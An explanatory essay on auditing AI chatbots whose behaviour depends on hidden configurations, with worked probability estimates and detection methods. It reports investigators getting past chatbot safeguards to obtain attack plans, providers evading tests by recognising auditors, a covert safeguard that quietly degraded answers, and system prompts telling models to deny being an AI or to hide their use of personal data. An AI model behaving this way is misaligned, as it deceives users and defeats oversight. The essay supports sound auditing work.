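# Auditing AI products whose behaviour depends on hidden settings

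## What a deployed AI product is made of, and why one test sees one version

A deployed AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a language model inside a larger piece of software. The company that runs it, the provider, gives the model instructions that users do not see, filters its answers, chooses which of several models answers each question, and can change any of this from one day to the next. An audit is a structured test of how the product behaves, usually against some standard of safety, accuracy or fairness. An auditor tests the product as the provider has set it up for one account at one moment, but readers tend to assume the result applies to the product in general.

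Some of the answers from the US government's chatbot at America.gov began to change while President Trump was still speaking at its launch event. Trump launched the chatbot on 29 September 2026 to answer the public's questions from official sources, and Associated Press reporters asked it about subjects on which he has made claims. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reports that the chatbot first said federal sources show no widespread fraud that changed the 2020 election, and that the Constitution bars anyone from winning the presidency more than twice. When asked about the election again, it replied that it could not answer "political questions", and it gave the same reply about Trump's impeachments and felony convictions.

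*Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the chatbot refused to tell Lotz who won when asked at about 9:15 the next morning. An editor in New Jersey also got refusals, but a colleague in Arkansas, using the same browser, got the electoral count, 306 to 232 for Biden. In Florida the answer varied with the wording of the question. By the time the article appeared later that day, Lotz was getting the original answers again. The refusals did not cover everything Trump disputes, since the chatbot was still contradicting him on inflation, according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

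Nobody outside the project could tell why. The experts Lotz consulted suggested several possible explanations. Someone may have changed the chatbot's instructions. The site runs on two models, Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok, which may handle such questions differently. It also stores some answers and reuses them for up to two hours. Or the question may be so close to what the chatbot treats as "too political" that the response varies by chance. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site. An auditor who tested at launch would have accurately described a chatbot that corrects the president about the 2020 election, while one who tested at 9:15 the next day might have described, just as accurately, a chatbot that declines to discuss it.

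Those two tests used different *configurations*, unless their results differed by chance alone. A configuration is the full set of choices, beyond the user's message, that determines how a product answers.

### The path of one message

*Caught in the Cascade*, a 2025 position paper by Neumann and Singh, gives the hypothetical example of a user who types "I'm feeling overwhelmed" into a workplace mental-health chatbot. A memory component adds the user's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A layer of therapeutic guidelines matches that pattern to its workplace protocol. A safety filter combines the signals and escalates the case as possible burnout. An audit of the underlying model would show that it can recognise distress, and an audit of the finished application would record the intervention, but neither would explain how a passing remark became a high-priority case.

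General-purpose assistants have more layers than this, and each of them can change the answer.

The model is the bottom layer of a deployed AI product. A *snapshot* is a version of the model whose weights (the learned numbers that make it up) are fixed. Developers often access the model through an *alias*, a stable name that the provider can point at different snapshots. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) traces one alias, deepseek-chat, which the Chinese company DeepSeek has offered since May 2024. Over nineteen months, it pointed to ten documented releases in succession. A product name like "GPT-5" is even less specific, because it refers to a family of models. Seven of the companies in the paper's sample run both a consumer chatbot and an API, the programming interface through which developers and most researchers query a model. None of the seven discloses which dated snapshot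 its chatbot uses.

A *router* decides which model gets the message. In mid-2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* described the default ChatGPT experience as "a single auto-switching system". OpenAI has since given paying users more of the choice. On its Plus and Pro plans, the fast Instant setting no longer switches to longer thinking by itself, although ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety", according to OpenAI. Usage limits also cause switches. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a subscriber on the $200 plan who uses up the weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro moves automatically to GPT-5.6. A tester working through a long list of questions could therefore begin on one model and finish on another. OpenAI also lets some businesses set the router to use a smaller reasoning model in place of the standard one.

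The next component is the *system prompt*, the instructions that the developer places before the user's first message. Much of a product's safety can depend on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety document on the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, reports that responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had worsened in some respects. Anthropic largely fixed the problem in claude.ai, its consumer app, by updating the system prompt, and it intends to address the problem in training for later models. A researcher who queried the same weights through the API, without that prompt, would presumably still get the worse responses.

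A *persona mode* is a selectable character or tone, usually created by a further set of instructions. The Decoder noted in March 2026 that ChatGPT had gained a "Nerdy" style. *Memory* brings in earlier conversations and stored preferences, so a fresh test account differs from one that someone has used for a year. *Retrieval* fetches documents and adds them to the model's input, and *tools* let the model search the web or run code. With either, the answer depends on what the search returns that day.

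*Filters* check the message on its way in or the answer on its way out. Many are classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect a topic. Filters can greatly affect a product's performance, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic calls "configurations" of one model with identical weights. Fable, the public version, has classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When one triggers, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions. Mythos, the version for vetted partners, runs without some of these safeguards. On cybersecurity tasks Fable performs about as well as Opus 4.8, but where no classifier triggers, it performs about as well as Mythos. A hacking test score would therefore mean little without the name of the configuration tested, which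 the system card identifies for each test.

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that did not notify users when it was triggered. When it detected work on frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models, the product still answered, but less well. Anthropic has since rewritten the system card's passage on this safeguard, but *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), preserves the original wording, which lists "prompt modification" and "steering vectors" among the methods. Prompt modification rewrites the request before the model receives it, and steering vectors push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Researchers protested within hours,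 some calling it secret sabotage, and within two days Anthropic had replaced it with the visible switch to Opus 4.8.

The last group of settings controls how the model produces text. Reasoning settings control how long it works before answering; ChatGPT's range from Instant through Medium, High and Extra High to Pro. A language model also chooses each piece of a word partly at random, and temperature controls how random the choice is. Because of this randomness, two different answers to the same question do not prove that two configurations exist, which is why the America.gov case remains unresolved. Developers can set the temperature to zero, but Abraham and Bucknall point out that this makes the output of one snapshot steadier without ensuring that the same snapshot will be there next month.

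Few people can see every component that shapes a product's answers. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) argues that the model's maker, the business that builds on it and the user each control some components and generally see only those. America.gov uses models from two companies on a site that belongs to the government, so even Google may be unable to say why an answer changed.

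### Changes after release

Providers revise these layers continually and announce some of the changes. In February 2026, OpenAI told users it was making GPT-5.2 Instant "more measured and grounded in tone" in both ChatGPT and the API, without changing the model's name. In August, it described a "new GPT-5.6 Sol" in ChatGPT with better factual accuracy and a more even tone, and again kept the old name.

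Abraham and Bucknall define a *silent update* as a change that materially affects how a deployed system behaves towards users and that the provider does not publicly disclose. An unannounced change to a safety classifier or a router counts, even if the model's weights stay the same. They sort changes into three kinds: those to the model, those to the system around it (prompts, filters, retrieval, routing) and those to the surface, such as a difference between the app and the API. Current rules apply mostly to the model, although many changes happen in the system around it. Fable's hidden safeguard gave users no way of knowing that an answer had been weakened, but it was not a silent update by this definition because a paragraph in the system card described it on release day.

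Developers may also publish safety results only after an updated product is in use. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 to respond better to people in distress, and estimated that the work cut undesirable responses by 65 to 80%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which compares the new version's safety results with those of the 15 August version, is dated 27 October, twenty-four days after the update. An auditor's August figures would have been wrong for the October version, even though the update was an improvement.

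### Who receives which version

Several versions of a product usually run at the same time. A *feature flag* is a software switch that turns a behaviour on or off for chosen users without a new release. Engineers use flags for *staged rollouts*, which give a change to a small share of users first and then to more, and for *A/B tests*, live experiments that randomly assign users to versions to compare the results. In either case, two auditors with identical accounts can get different versions, even if they ask the same questions in the same minute.

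Other selectors depend on who the user is. In early December 2026, OpenAI was still rolling out GPT-6 to eligible paid accounts, while free users were getting a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Since September, subscribers on OpenAI's cheaper Go plan have had a "mini" version of the voice model that Plus subscribers get. Region determines whether a product is available and can affect where the provider runs the model. Age is now a selector too. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) describes the version that OpenAI introduced in August for users it identifies as 13 to 17. This version has tighter limits on self-harm, violence and sexual content, and is barred from suggesting that it has feelings for the user. An adult researcher who tests from an ordinary account learns little about it.

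The numbers grow by multiplication. Take a modest product with ten on/off flags, five personas, four subscription tiers and twenty regions. The flags alone allow 2 × 2 × … × 2, ten times over, or 1,024 combinations, and

1,024 × 5 × 4 × 20 = 409,600 configurations.

Testing every combination of settings once, at one minute each, would take more than nine months, and adding one more on/off flag would double that time. This estimate excludes memory, model version and the wording of the system prompt.

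The figure of 409,600 also overstates the problem, because it counts the whole *configuration space*, which is everything the provider could serve. The *live* part is what some user is receiving now, and it may be far smaller. If seven of the ten flags are set the same way for everybody, only three still vary, and the count drops to 8 × 5 × 4 × 20 = 3,200. Most users may be receiving one of only a few dozen of those. An auditor who knew what share of users received each version could start with the most common ones, but that information is in the provider's records, and a version that reaches few people can still do serious harm. A tester sampling traffic at random would need about 10,000 requests for a 95% chance of including one affected by Fable's hidden safeguard, at a rate of 0.03%, and would then have to notice that the answer was worse than it should be. A tester who knew which topic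 triggered the safeguard could ask about it directly.

### Why audits miss versions, and who carries them out

An audit can miss a version of a product because nobody told the auditor it existed, or because the provider introduced it after the test, which can happen in good faith. The provider may also have recognised the tester and served a special version, as carmakers did with emissions *defeat devices*, designs that meet a standard under test conditions but not in normal use. A list of configurations helps an auditor who did not know where to look, but it goes out of date with the next change. Repeated testing catches later versions, though a provider that recognises the tester can pass every time. All three cases involve choices the provider makes; a model that works out for itself that it is being tested is a separate problem.

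Auditors' access varies widely. Academic researchers, journalists and campaign groups mostly carry out *outside tests*, with only the access a user or customer has. The child-safety group Common Sense Media tested the teen version of ChatGPT this way and judged it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Hired or invited auditors may get a model before release. The evaluation group METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, both examined Anthropic's new models, and the Institute also probed Fable's safeguards. Some regulators can demand documents, while other public bodies test much as a researcher would. The Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's watchdog, tested four leading chatbots and found that all of them produced information that could help with a terrorist attack, according to FedScoop's *Claude,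 ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

There are five main views on what evaluators and regulators should do about hidden settings. The first is that auditors should test the product from outside, through ordinary accounts, because what users receive is what can help or harm them. The second is that providers should have to list their configurations and log every material change, so that auditors know what there is to test. Supporters of the third view doubt that a provider's own list is enough, and would send inspectors in to read the flags and the *exposure logs*, which record which user received which version and when. The fourth view is more technical and would require a *chain of custody*, a checkable link from the version that someone evaluated to the version that the provider serves. The fifth view opposes the other four, arguing that full disclosure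 would cost too much and help attackers, and that providers should reveal less while auditors concentrate on the configurations that could do the most damage.

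## The case for testing the product as users receive it

A model's weights harm nobody until a provider serves them, together with a system prompt, filters and whichever flags are on that day. People who favour outside tests therefore conclude that auditors should judge the answer on the user's screen. That answer reflects every layer, so an auditor can measure the combined effect without knowing what produced it. For example, Common Sense Media did not need a list of OpenAI's flags to judge the teen version of ChatGPT.

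Outside testers also do not have to trust the provider. A provider's own list of configurations may be incomplete or a week out of date. Inspecting the logs requires an invitation or a legal power, while testing the product requires only an account. A provider can turn away individual researchers, but it cannot turn away everyone who might be one and still offer a consumer product. Even people who prefer one of the other approaches need outside tests to check that the provider's list matches what users get.

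The practice of auditing deployed systems from the outside, often through the same interface as their users, is older than today's chatbots. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) place their work in this tradition of algorithm auditing, citing a 2014 paper by Sandvig and colleagues. Others have since applied the approach to AI search engines and Amazon's customer-service chatbot. Many evaluators still prefer to test through the API, which is easier to automate but is a different access surface from the chat interface. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than through the chat interface.

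### The steps of an outside test

An outside test starts with creating accounts. Wang and colleagues created five for ChatGPT, three for Claude and three for Google's Gemini. They used the same plan and visible settings for each provider's accounts and sent everything from one network, which suited their aim of comparing the app with the API while holding everything else equal. An auditor looking for hidden versions has to vary the accounts by region, subscription tier and user age, and should include some that are not new. To learn which of these factors matters, the auditor compares accounts that differ in only one, such as two free adult accounts in different states.

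Each question needs a fresh session. In the same study, the researchers used a new browser profile with no cookies or history for every run, and asked every question in an empty chat with memory switched off. They also turned off web search and other tools in ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini had no such switch, so they added a line asking it not to search. Clean sessions make results comparable, but most regular users don't have them. Someone with a year of stored conversations may get different answers, so a test with fresh accounts describes the product as a new user receives it.

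Auditors must also submit the prompts together, since a provider can update a model overnight. Wang and colleagues wrote software that waited until every session had the right model selected and the question typed in, then submitted all the prompts within seconds.

An auditor repeats each question because the model chooses its words partly at random. If a product gives a bad answer one time in five, a single run will probably miss it, while five runs have a 67% chance of catching it. Wang and colleagues ran each question five times and rotated the runs among their accounts. An auditor looking for hidden versions would do better to repeat the question several times within each account. If answers vary as much within one account as they do between accounts, chance is enough to explain the variation. Asking America.gov the same question five times at the same moment from each of ten accounts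 in New Jersey and ten in Arkansas would have given strong evidence of whether location affected its refusals.

Wang and colleagues compared seven systems on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), making 63 comparisons. Even if the systems did not differ, about three of those would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, so they applied a statistical correction. They graded the answers with software, checked 1,280 of the grades by hand, and agreed with 98.7% of them.

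Finally, the auditor records everything visible: the date and time, the plan, the region, the language, the model name on the screen, every setting, any notice that the product has switched models, and the full text of the conversation. The name on the screen is often the best available identification of the model. Wang and colleagues had to match each chatbot to the API model that seemed closest.

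Testing products this way is slow. To avoid setting off bot detection, the researchers asked no more than 150 questions in any three hours, and they waited two hours whenever a provider cut them off. They also cut six of their benchmarks from 28,659 questions in total to 858. Running these and the other three benchmarks five times still took 7,290 questions for each system, or six days of continuous work at that pace. They collected data from 6 March to 24 May 2026, and any of the products could have changed during that time.

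### How many accounts it takes

Suppose a provider serves some version of its product to a share *p* of users, picked at random. One account misses that version with probability 1 − *p*. If *n* accounts are independent of each other, they all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one of them receives it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a setting is rolled out to 1% of accounts, the chance that at least one of five test accounts has it is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. A 95% chance requires 299 accounts. When the share of accounts with the setting, *p*, is small, the number needed for a 95% chance is about 3/*p*.

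| Share of users who get the version | Accounts for a 95% chance of including it | Chance with five accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 97% |
| 10% | 29 | 41% |
| 1% | 299 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 0.5% |

A handful of accounts is therefore enough to detect a version that half of users receive, but too few to reliably detect an early rollout. By this formula, the five ChatGPT accounts in the study by Wang and colleagues gave 95% confidence of detecting only versions served to about 45% of users or more. For the three Claude accounts, the figure was 63%. The researchers say they cannot rule out A/B tests. A small share of users can still be a lot of people. By the researchers' figures, more than 900 million people use ChatGPT every week, so 1% is more than nine million.

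The formula can also understate how many accounts a tester needs. It assumes that the accounts are independent, but a provider may assign a flag by company or by network, in which case five accounts in one office count as one. It also assumes that every account is eligible. If a rollout goes only to accounts more than a month old, no number of new accounts will receive it. The tester must also notice the altered behaviour after receiving it, and one who would recognise it only half the time needs 598 accounts for a 1% rollout. Asking more questions from the same accounts improves the chance of noticing the change, but it improves the chance of receiving it only if the provider picks a version for each message, as a router does, rather than keeping each account in its assigned group.

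Covering every region and tier multiplies the number of accounts an audit needs. The modest product described earlier had four tiers and twenty regions, or 80 combinations. Finding a 1% rollout that might be running in any one of them would take 80 × 299, or 23,920 accounts. No journalist or university has that many. Volunteers who let researchers run questions through their accounts would provide a more realistic mix of ages, places and histories, but the researchers would have to protect the volunteers' conversations.

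### Telling whether the model has changed

Receiving a different version is useful only if the tester can tell it is different. Asking the model what it is, the simplest method, works badly. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) used a system prompt to tell three other companies' models that they were Meta's Llama, and the models' answers about their identity became much less reliable. The models answered questions about size or version correctly less than 5% of the time.

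Another approach is to ask the same test questions at intervals and compare the scores. Chen, Zaharia and Zou did this with ChatGPT in 2023 and showed that its behaviour drifted. Their finding is now out of date, since OpenAI has replaced those models many times. The method also misses small changes. Cai and colleagues compared models with *quantised* copies, which store the weights at lower precision to save memory and money. On one widely used exam, a large Llama model scored 78.2% and its quantised copy scored 77.8%.

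Testers can instead compare samples of text, for example by training a classifier to recognise a model's style. Earlier work had reported about 98% accuracy in telling different models apart and about 80% for larger and smaller models from one series. Cai and colleagues trained such classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version to distinguish original models from quantised copies, but accuracy stayed around 50%, no better than chance.

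A more general test needs no training. The tester collects answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, and measures how similar any two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same *token* (a word or piece of a word). The test statistic, called maximum mean discrepancy, is

(average similarity within the service's answers) + (average similarity within the copy's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups).

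If both groups come from the same model, the result should be close to zero. To find out how far from zero it could be by chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the groups 1,000 times and recalculates the result each time. Cai and colleagues found that the test did poorly on smaller models, detecting the quantised copy less than 20% of the time even when it supplied every answer. The test did better on larger models, but when the copy supplied only one answer in five, it flagged a difference about 5% of the time, which is how often it would wrongly flag an honest provider.

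Token probabilities, which some APIs return for each token the model wrote, are more revealing because they change with small changes in the weights, including quantisation. Cai and colleagues rate this the strongest software method, but do not consider it accurate enough to establish which model is running. The probabilities also vary slightly with the hardware, and checking them against a claimed model requires a copy of that model. As of March 2025, several providers, including Anthropic, returned no probabilities. A tester without the weights can still save outputs and compare them with those from a month later, which may show that something has changed but not what the service was running on either date.

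The newest design gets more out of text alone. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, consider a seller that advertises one model and quietly answers a fraction of requests with a cheaper one. The auditor has the weights of the advertised model, and uses them to calculate how surprising each returned answer would be if that model had written it. A token's surprisal, *s*, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. For each position the auditor also works out the surprisal to expect on average, *H*, and its variance, *σ*². The score for a whole answer is

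*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √(Σ*σ*²),

which is roughly the number of standard deviations by which the answer is stranger than it should be.

Honest sellers also produce strange text. The clearest example is a high temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely words more often. A substitute model has a similar effect, because it more often chooses words to which the expected model assigns low probability. Exam scores are ambiguous in the same way. Cai and colleagues point out that when a provider hides its temperature, a poor result could come from a high setting or a substitute model. Repetition penalties and undocumented system prompts also change the text.

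*API-TAIL* tests for occasional substitution of another model, which produces a few very strange answers among normal ones, whereas a change of temperature makes all the answers somewhat stranger. The auditor first finds the temperature at which the scores for the whole batch balance out around zero, which accounts for most of the general shift, and then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set the limit for that count, the auditor runs the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and chooses a limit at which each would fail at most 5% of the time. For a batch of 200 answers, the limits were between five and eight. At a substitution rate of 10%, about 20 of the 200 would come from the other model.

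Mei and colleagues tried this on real services selling two open models, one from the Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family. None of the 26 ordinary honest services failed the audit more than 6.9% of the time. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, the audit caught the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute, model and type of request, and the median detection rate was 99%. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges. Two earlier tests, including an adapted form of the similarity comparison, caught none of the 10% swaps on short answers once adjusted to tolerate the same range of honest settings.

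The audit had the most trouble catching the previous release of the same Qwen model, which is what users would get if a provider silently switched between neighbouring versions. On long answers with default settings, it caught that release 69% of the time when one host served it. When the developer's own platform served it, the audit never caught it more than 7% of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted. The audit also missed some quantised versions, at least on short answers.

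Honest sellers can also fail this audit. One service that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. When the researchers left repetition penalties out of their list of legitimate settings, the failure rate for the model developer's own service rose to 27%. ChatGPT and Claude both run with long system prompts, and because their makers do not release the weights, outsiders could not run this audit on them in its present form. For an auditor of configurations, however, flagging a system prompt is not exactly a mistake, because the product does behave differently from the bare model. But the auditor cannot tell from the count alone whether the cause is a prompt or a swapped model.

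### Finding a difference without finding its cause

That ambiguity is the most serious weakness of outside testing. Wang and colleagues tried to explain the gap between the chatbots and their APIs by making the APIs imitate the chatbots. They added publicly circulated system prompts and varied the temperature and reasoning settings. Some of these changes affected the results, but none reliably closed the gap. In such cases, the tester can report that two versions differ but must rely on the provider to explain why.

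Supporters can fairly answer that a documented difference puts pressure on a provider to explain it, and that a user who got a dangerous answer was in danger whatever the cause. But the pressure does not always work. The White House did not explain the changes at America.gov, even though reporters documented them within a day. A regulator who wants to be sure that a fault is corrected and stays corrected will eventually need to know which component caused it.

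Providers can also obstruct these audits, intentionally or not. Bot detection meant to stop spam and fraud may block an auditor who sends identical questions from hundreds of accounts. Terms of service may forbid automated queries or accounts in invented names, so even a careful tester risks suspension or a lawsuit. A provider that recognises the test questions can route them to the genuine model and everyone else's questions to a cheaper one, which Cai and colleagues call benchmark evasion. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) consider tests of this kind brittle and propose a hidden statistical mark in the model's reasoning summaries instead. That requires the provider's cooperation, which outside testers aim to do without.

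The usual answer to the legal problem is a *safe harbour*, a commitment that testers who act in good faith will not be sued or have their accounts suspended. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers make this commitment to researchers who study safety in the public interest. It would remove a deterrent, especially for academics without a legal department, but it would not help testers find a change rolled out to 1% of users or identify what caused a difference.

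If researchers must register their accounts beforehand to qualify for protection, the provider learns which accounts to treat well, and the test loses its main attraction, its independence. Granting protection afterwards, once the tester has published the method and shown that it did no harm, avoids this problem. The drawback for the provider is that it could not tell researchers from attackers during the test, and would sometimes suspend a researcher. The rule would then need to require the provider to restore the account.

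### The US government's covert test

In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without the companies' knowledge, rather than asking them for documents or a demonstration. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, reports that the prompts triggered safeguards on every platform and that investigators got past them with common techniques. The investigators then checked with experts that the resulting attack plans were feasible. According to FedScoop, GAO's Kevin Walsh took the results as a sign that the companies do not fully control their products.

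The published findings record little about the configurations tested beyond the four platforms and the season. The most detailed public account of the set-up is *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a blog post by a company founder who writes about chatbot failures. According to Brinsa, the investigators used individual accounts and posed as ordinary people with little knowledge of AI. They began with free access, then bought subscriptions to Claude Pro, Google AI Pro and SuperGrok when they needed higher usage limits. Free and paying users often get different models, so an investigator who upgraded partway through may have tested two configurations under one name. Anyone repeating the work would need to know which tier produced the decisive answers.

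GAO identifies the platforms in its results only as A to D. It redacted model information to prevent misuse, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), and shared its findings with the companies when they asked. There are good reasons to keep the prompts secret, but the model version, plan and dates for each platform are much less dangerous, and GAO could publish them without revealing which platform was which letter. The letters prevent unfair rankings, since each platform faced only one of two attack scenarios. Anthropic still disputed the comparison between models, FedScoop reports.

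Testers should keep their own transcripts because companies can delete the chat history. Brinsa reports that one company suspended the covert account after the test, and that two others deleted parts of the chat history the following day. GAO could not tell whether those deletions were safeguards or errors.

GAO's investigators held whole conversations with ChatGPT, as a user would, and got what they were looking for. OpenAI, which had the records, told GAO that it had reviewed 325 responses and found three that fell short of its current policies. That rate, under 1%, would look like a good result in an audit that graded answers one at a time.

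ABC News reports that the investigators ran the experiment once on each platform. Brinsa adds that they planned to stop as soon as a platform produced potentially feasible information. Such a test can show that a version then in service failed, but not how often the product fails. A failure on the first account tried is unlikely to come from a version that only 1% of users receive. If all four platforms had refused throughout, the investigators would not have tested any version those accounts did not receive.

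All four companies say their products have improved since the spring. One more covert run on each product could prove that a weakness remains. If GAO found nothing in those runs, it would need to test many more accounts and record what each one was served before it could say the weakness was gone.

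## The case for making providers declare configurations and log changes

Only the four companies can list the versions of their chatbots that GAO's investigators missed. Each time a message arrives, a provider's software has to look up which model, prompt and filters to apply, so the settings must already exist somewhere in machine-readable form. An outsider may need hundreds of accounts to come across a version that the provider could find by querying its own records.

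Supporters of mandatory declaration want the law to require each provider to keep a register of the configurations it serves and a dated log of material changes, and to make the provider liable for omissions. An entry for a configuration might list its model snapshot, system prompt, filters and flags, the accounts and regions that receive it, the share of users, the start date, and the safety evaluation that covers it. An auditor who read that a stricter filter applied only to teenagers' accounts could set up such an account and test it.

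Liability for omissions would also help regulators, because it is hard to prove that a chatbot's answer harmed somebody. To prove an omission, they would need only the provider's register and one piece of evidence that the provider ran a filter not listed in it.

Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard shows that a declaration can lead to a change even without a regulator. Outside testers would probably not have found the safeguard for a long time, yet one paragraph in a system card was enough to get it replaced. But Anthropic chose to write that paragraph, and a company with a worse secret would need a stronger reason to disclose it.

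### What outsiders can connect today

Most large providers already publish a good deal about safety. Abraham and Bucknall examined whether any of it can be tied to what users receive. They scored nine companies that sell access to their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) on 29 questions, such as whether a developer can pin a version that will not change without notice. The average score was 16.4 out of 37 points, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 points, and Meta lowest, with 8.

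| What the provider does | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Keeps public release notes or a changelog | 8 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents a version identifier that developers can pin | 5 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its release notes | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated | 1 |
| Lets an outsider link a served answer to the evaluation describing it | 0 |

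GPT-5 is one of the best-documented systems in the sample, but OpenAI's forty-page system card does not match the models it covers to the snapshots in the API. The card gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. ChatGPT users do not even get a snapshot name. Anthropic came closest to making this connection. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, although some of the figures on dangerous abilities are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. A customer who calls that snapshot through the API still has to take Anthropic's word that the weights, prompt and classifiers match the ones in the card.

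The same model name can also refer to different products at different companies. Abraham and Bucknall scored seven hosts, companies that run other developers' models for paying customers. Microsoft's Azure adds a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, but OpenAI's own API does not. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI discloses whether it has quantised each model. The developer's safety results may therefore not hold for a business that uses the model through another company.

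Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine developers as restricting benchmarking in their terms of service, but this depends on a broad reading. Only Cohere's terms prohibit benchmarking by name. The other five companies forbid using the service to build competing products, which may or may not cover publishing a comparison. A careful university lawyer would still raise the risk, because Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause in July 2025, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

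Cohere also has the highest percentage score of the nine, 62.9%, because two of the questions do not apply to a company without a consumer chatbot. A high score therefore means good documentation, and a provider can earn one while banning people from checking that documentation. One person did all the scoring, and a co-author audited the evidence afterwards. Because only public evidence counted, a provider with excellent internal logs could score zero on many of the questions. If such logs are common, a duty to declare would be less of a burden than providers might suggest, since they would mainly be publishing records they already keep.

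### Three triggers, and one edit to a system prompt

A duty to log "material" changes leaves the provider to decide what is material. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers that are more specific, each with its own consequence.

A *capability trigger* applies when a change moves benchmark scores past a set threshold, significantly alters refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts, or gives the product a new dangerous ability. The provider then has to repeat the full safety evaluation. A *drift trigger* applies when answers to a large fixed set of prompts move too far from earlier answers. The provider then has to update its documentation. A *component trigger* applies whenever the provider modifies a part of the system around the model, such as the system prompt, a classifier, the router, the tools or the computing budget for each answer. The provider has to log that change within a fixed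 period. The paper's numerical thresholds are only illustrations.

Suppose a provider adds one line to its chatbot's system prompt telling it to decline questions about who won an election. The component trigger applies at once. The provider then asks its 2,000 standard questions again to check for drift. The chatbot now refuses all ten questions about elections, but these are only 0.5% of the set, so the change could easily fall within normal variation. The safety prompts cover subjects like weapons and self-harm, so their refusal rate stays the same, the capability trigger does not apply, and the change produces only one log entry.

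That may be enough if the log entry is informative. An auditor who read "System prompt edited, 30 September" would know to test again but not what to ask. If the entry also quoted the new line or described it plainly, the auditor would know the right question.

Some edits improve safety, like the one Anthropic made to claude.ai's prompt to correct its responses on suicide and self-harm. Such an edit is meant to change answers to the kind of prompt a safety set contains, so it could well set off the capability trigger. Requiring a full evaluation before release would leave users with the worse version until the evaluation was finished, but allowing release first would also let harmful edits reach users before they were evaluated. For prompts, a short deadline for evaluation after release seems the better compromise, because a provider can reverse them in minutes.

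Providers could also learn to do well on the fixed prompts while behaviour drifted elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the prompts or letting qualified outsiders hold private ones, but accept that neither would fully solve the problem. The component trigger avoids this problem because it depends on what the provider changed, not on a score. But a company running hundreds of live experiments would log so many changes that the log would be unreadable unless each entry also recorded how many users received the change and for how long.

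### What 88 system prompts contained

If providers had to disclose their system prompts, someone would have to review them. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *AISPA* with prompts from 88 commercial AI products. A language model picked out candidate passages, six trained annotators screened them, and three experts settled the labels. They sorted the passages under eight headings, including honesty about being an AI, privacy and manipulation, and marked each as protecting users or working against them. The "problematic" label required all three experts to agree.

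The paper's headline figures are 3,249 instructions reviewed and roughly 40% of products (34 of 88, or 38.6%) with at least one instruction against users' interests. The final dataset is smaller than the headline count. It has 2,420 labels on 1,818 passages, and only 74 of those labels are problematic. All but one of the products also had at least one protective instruction.

Some of the 74 are hard to defend. One prompt instructs the model never to say that it is an AI, and another instructs it to use the user's personal information in its answers without revealing that it has access to it. Others are closer to ordinary design choices. The most common problems fell under user control and manipulation, and Lin and colleagues trace many of these to coding assistants and agents that act without asking for confirmation, which many programmers want them to do. The 40% therefore includes both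 deception and some settings that reasonable customers would choose.

Lin and colleagues took the prompts from six public collections on the code-sharing site GitHub rather than through any official channel. The collections hold leaked prompts and some that companies had disclosed. Their maintainers said they extract each prompt several times in separate chats to check that the chatbot is not inventing it. Lin and colleagues also compared the collections with one another. Of the 88 prompts, 38 had no counterpart in another collection, and 22 of the 50 that did have one overlapped with it by more than 70%.

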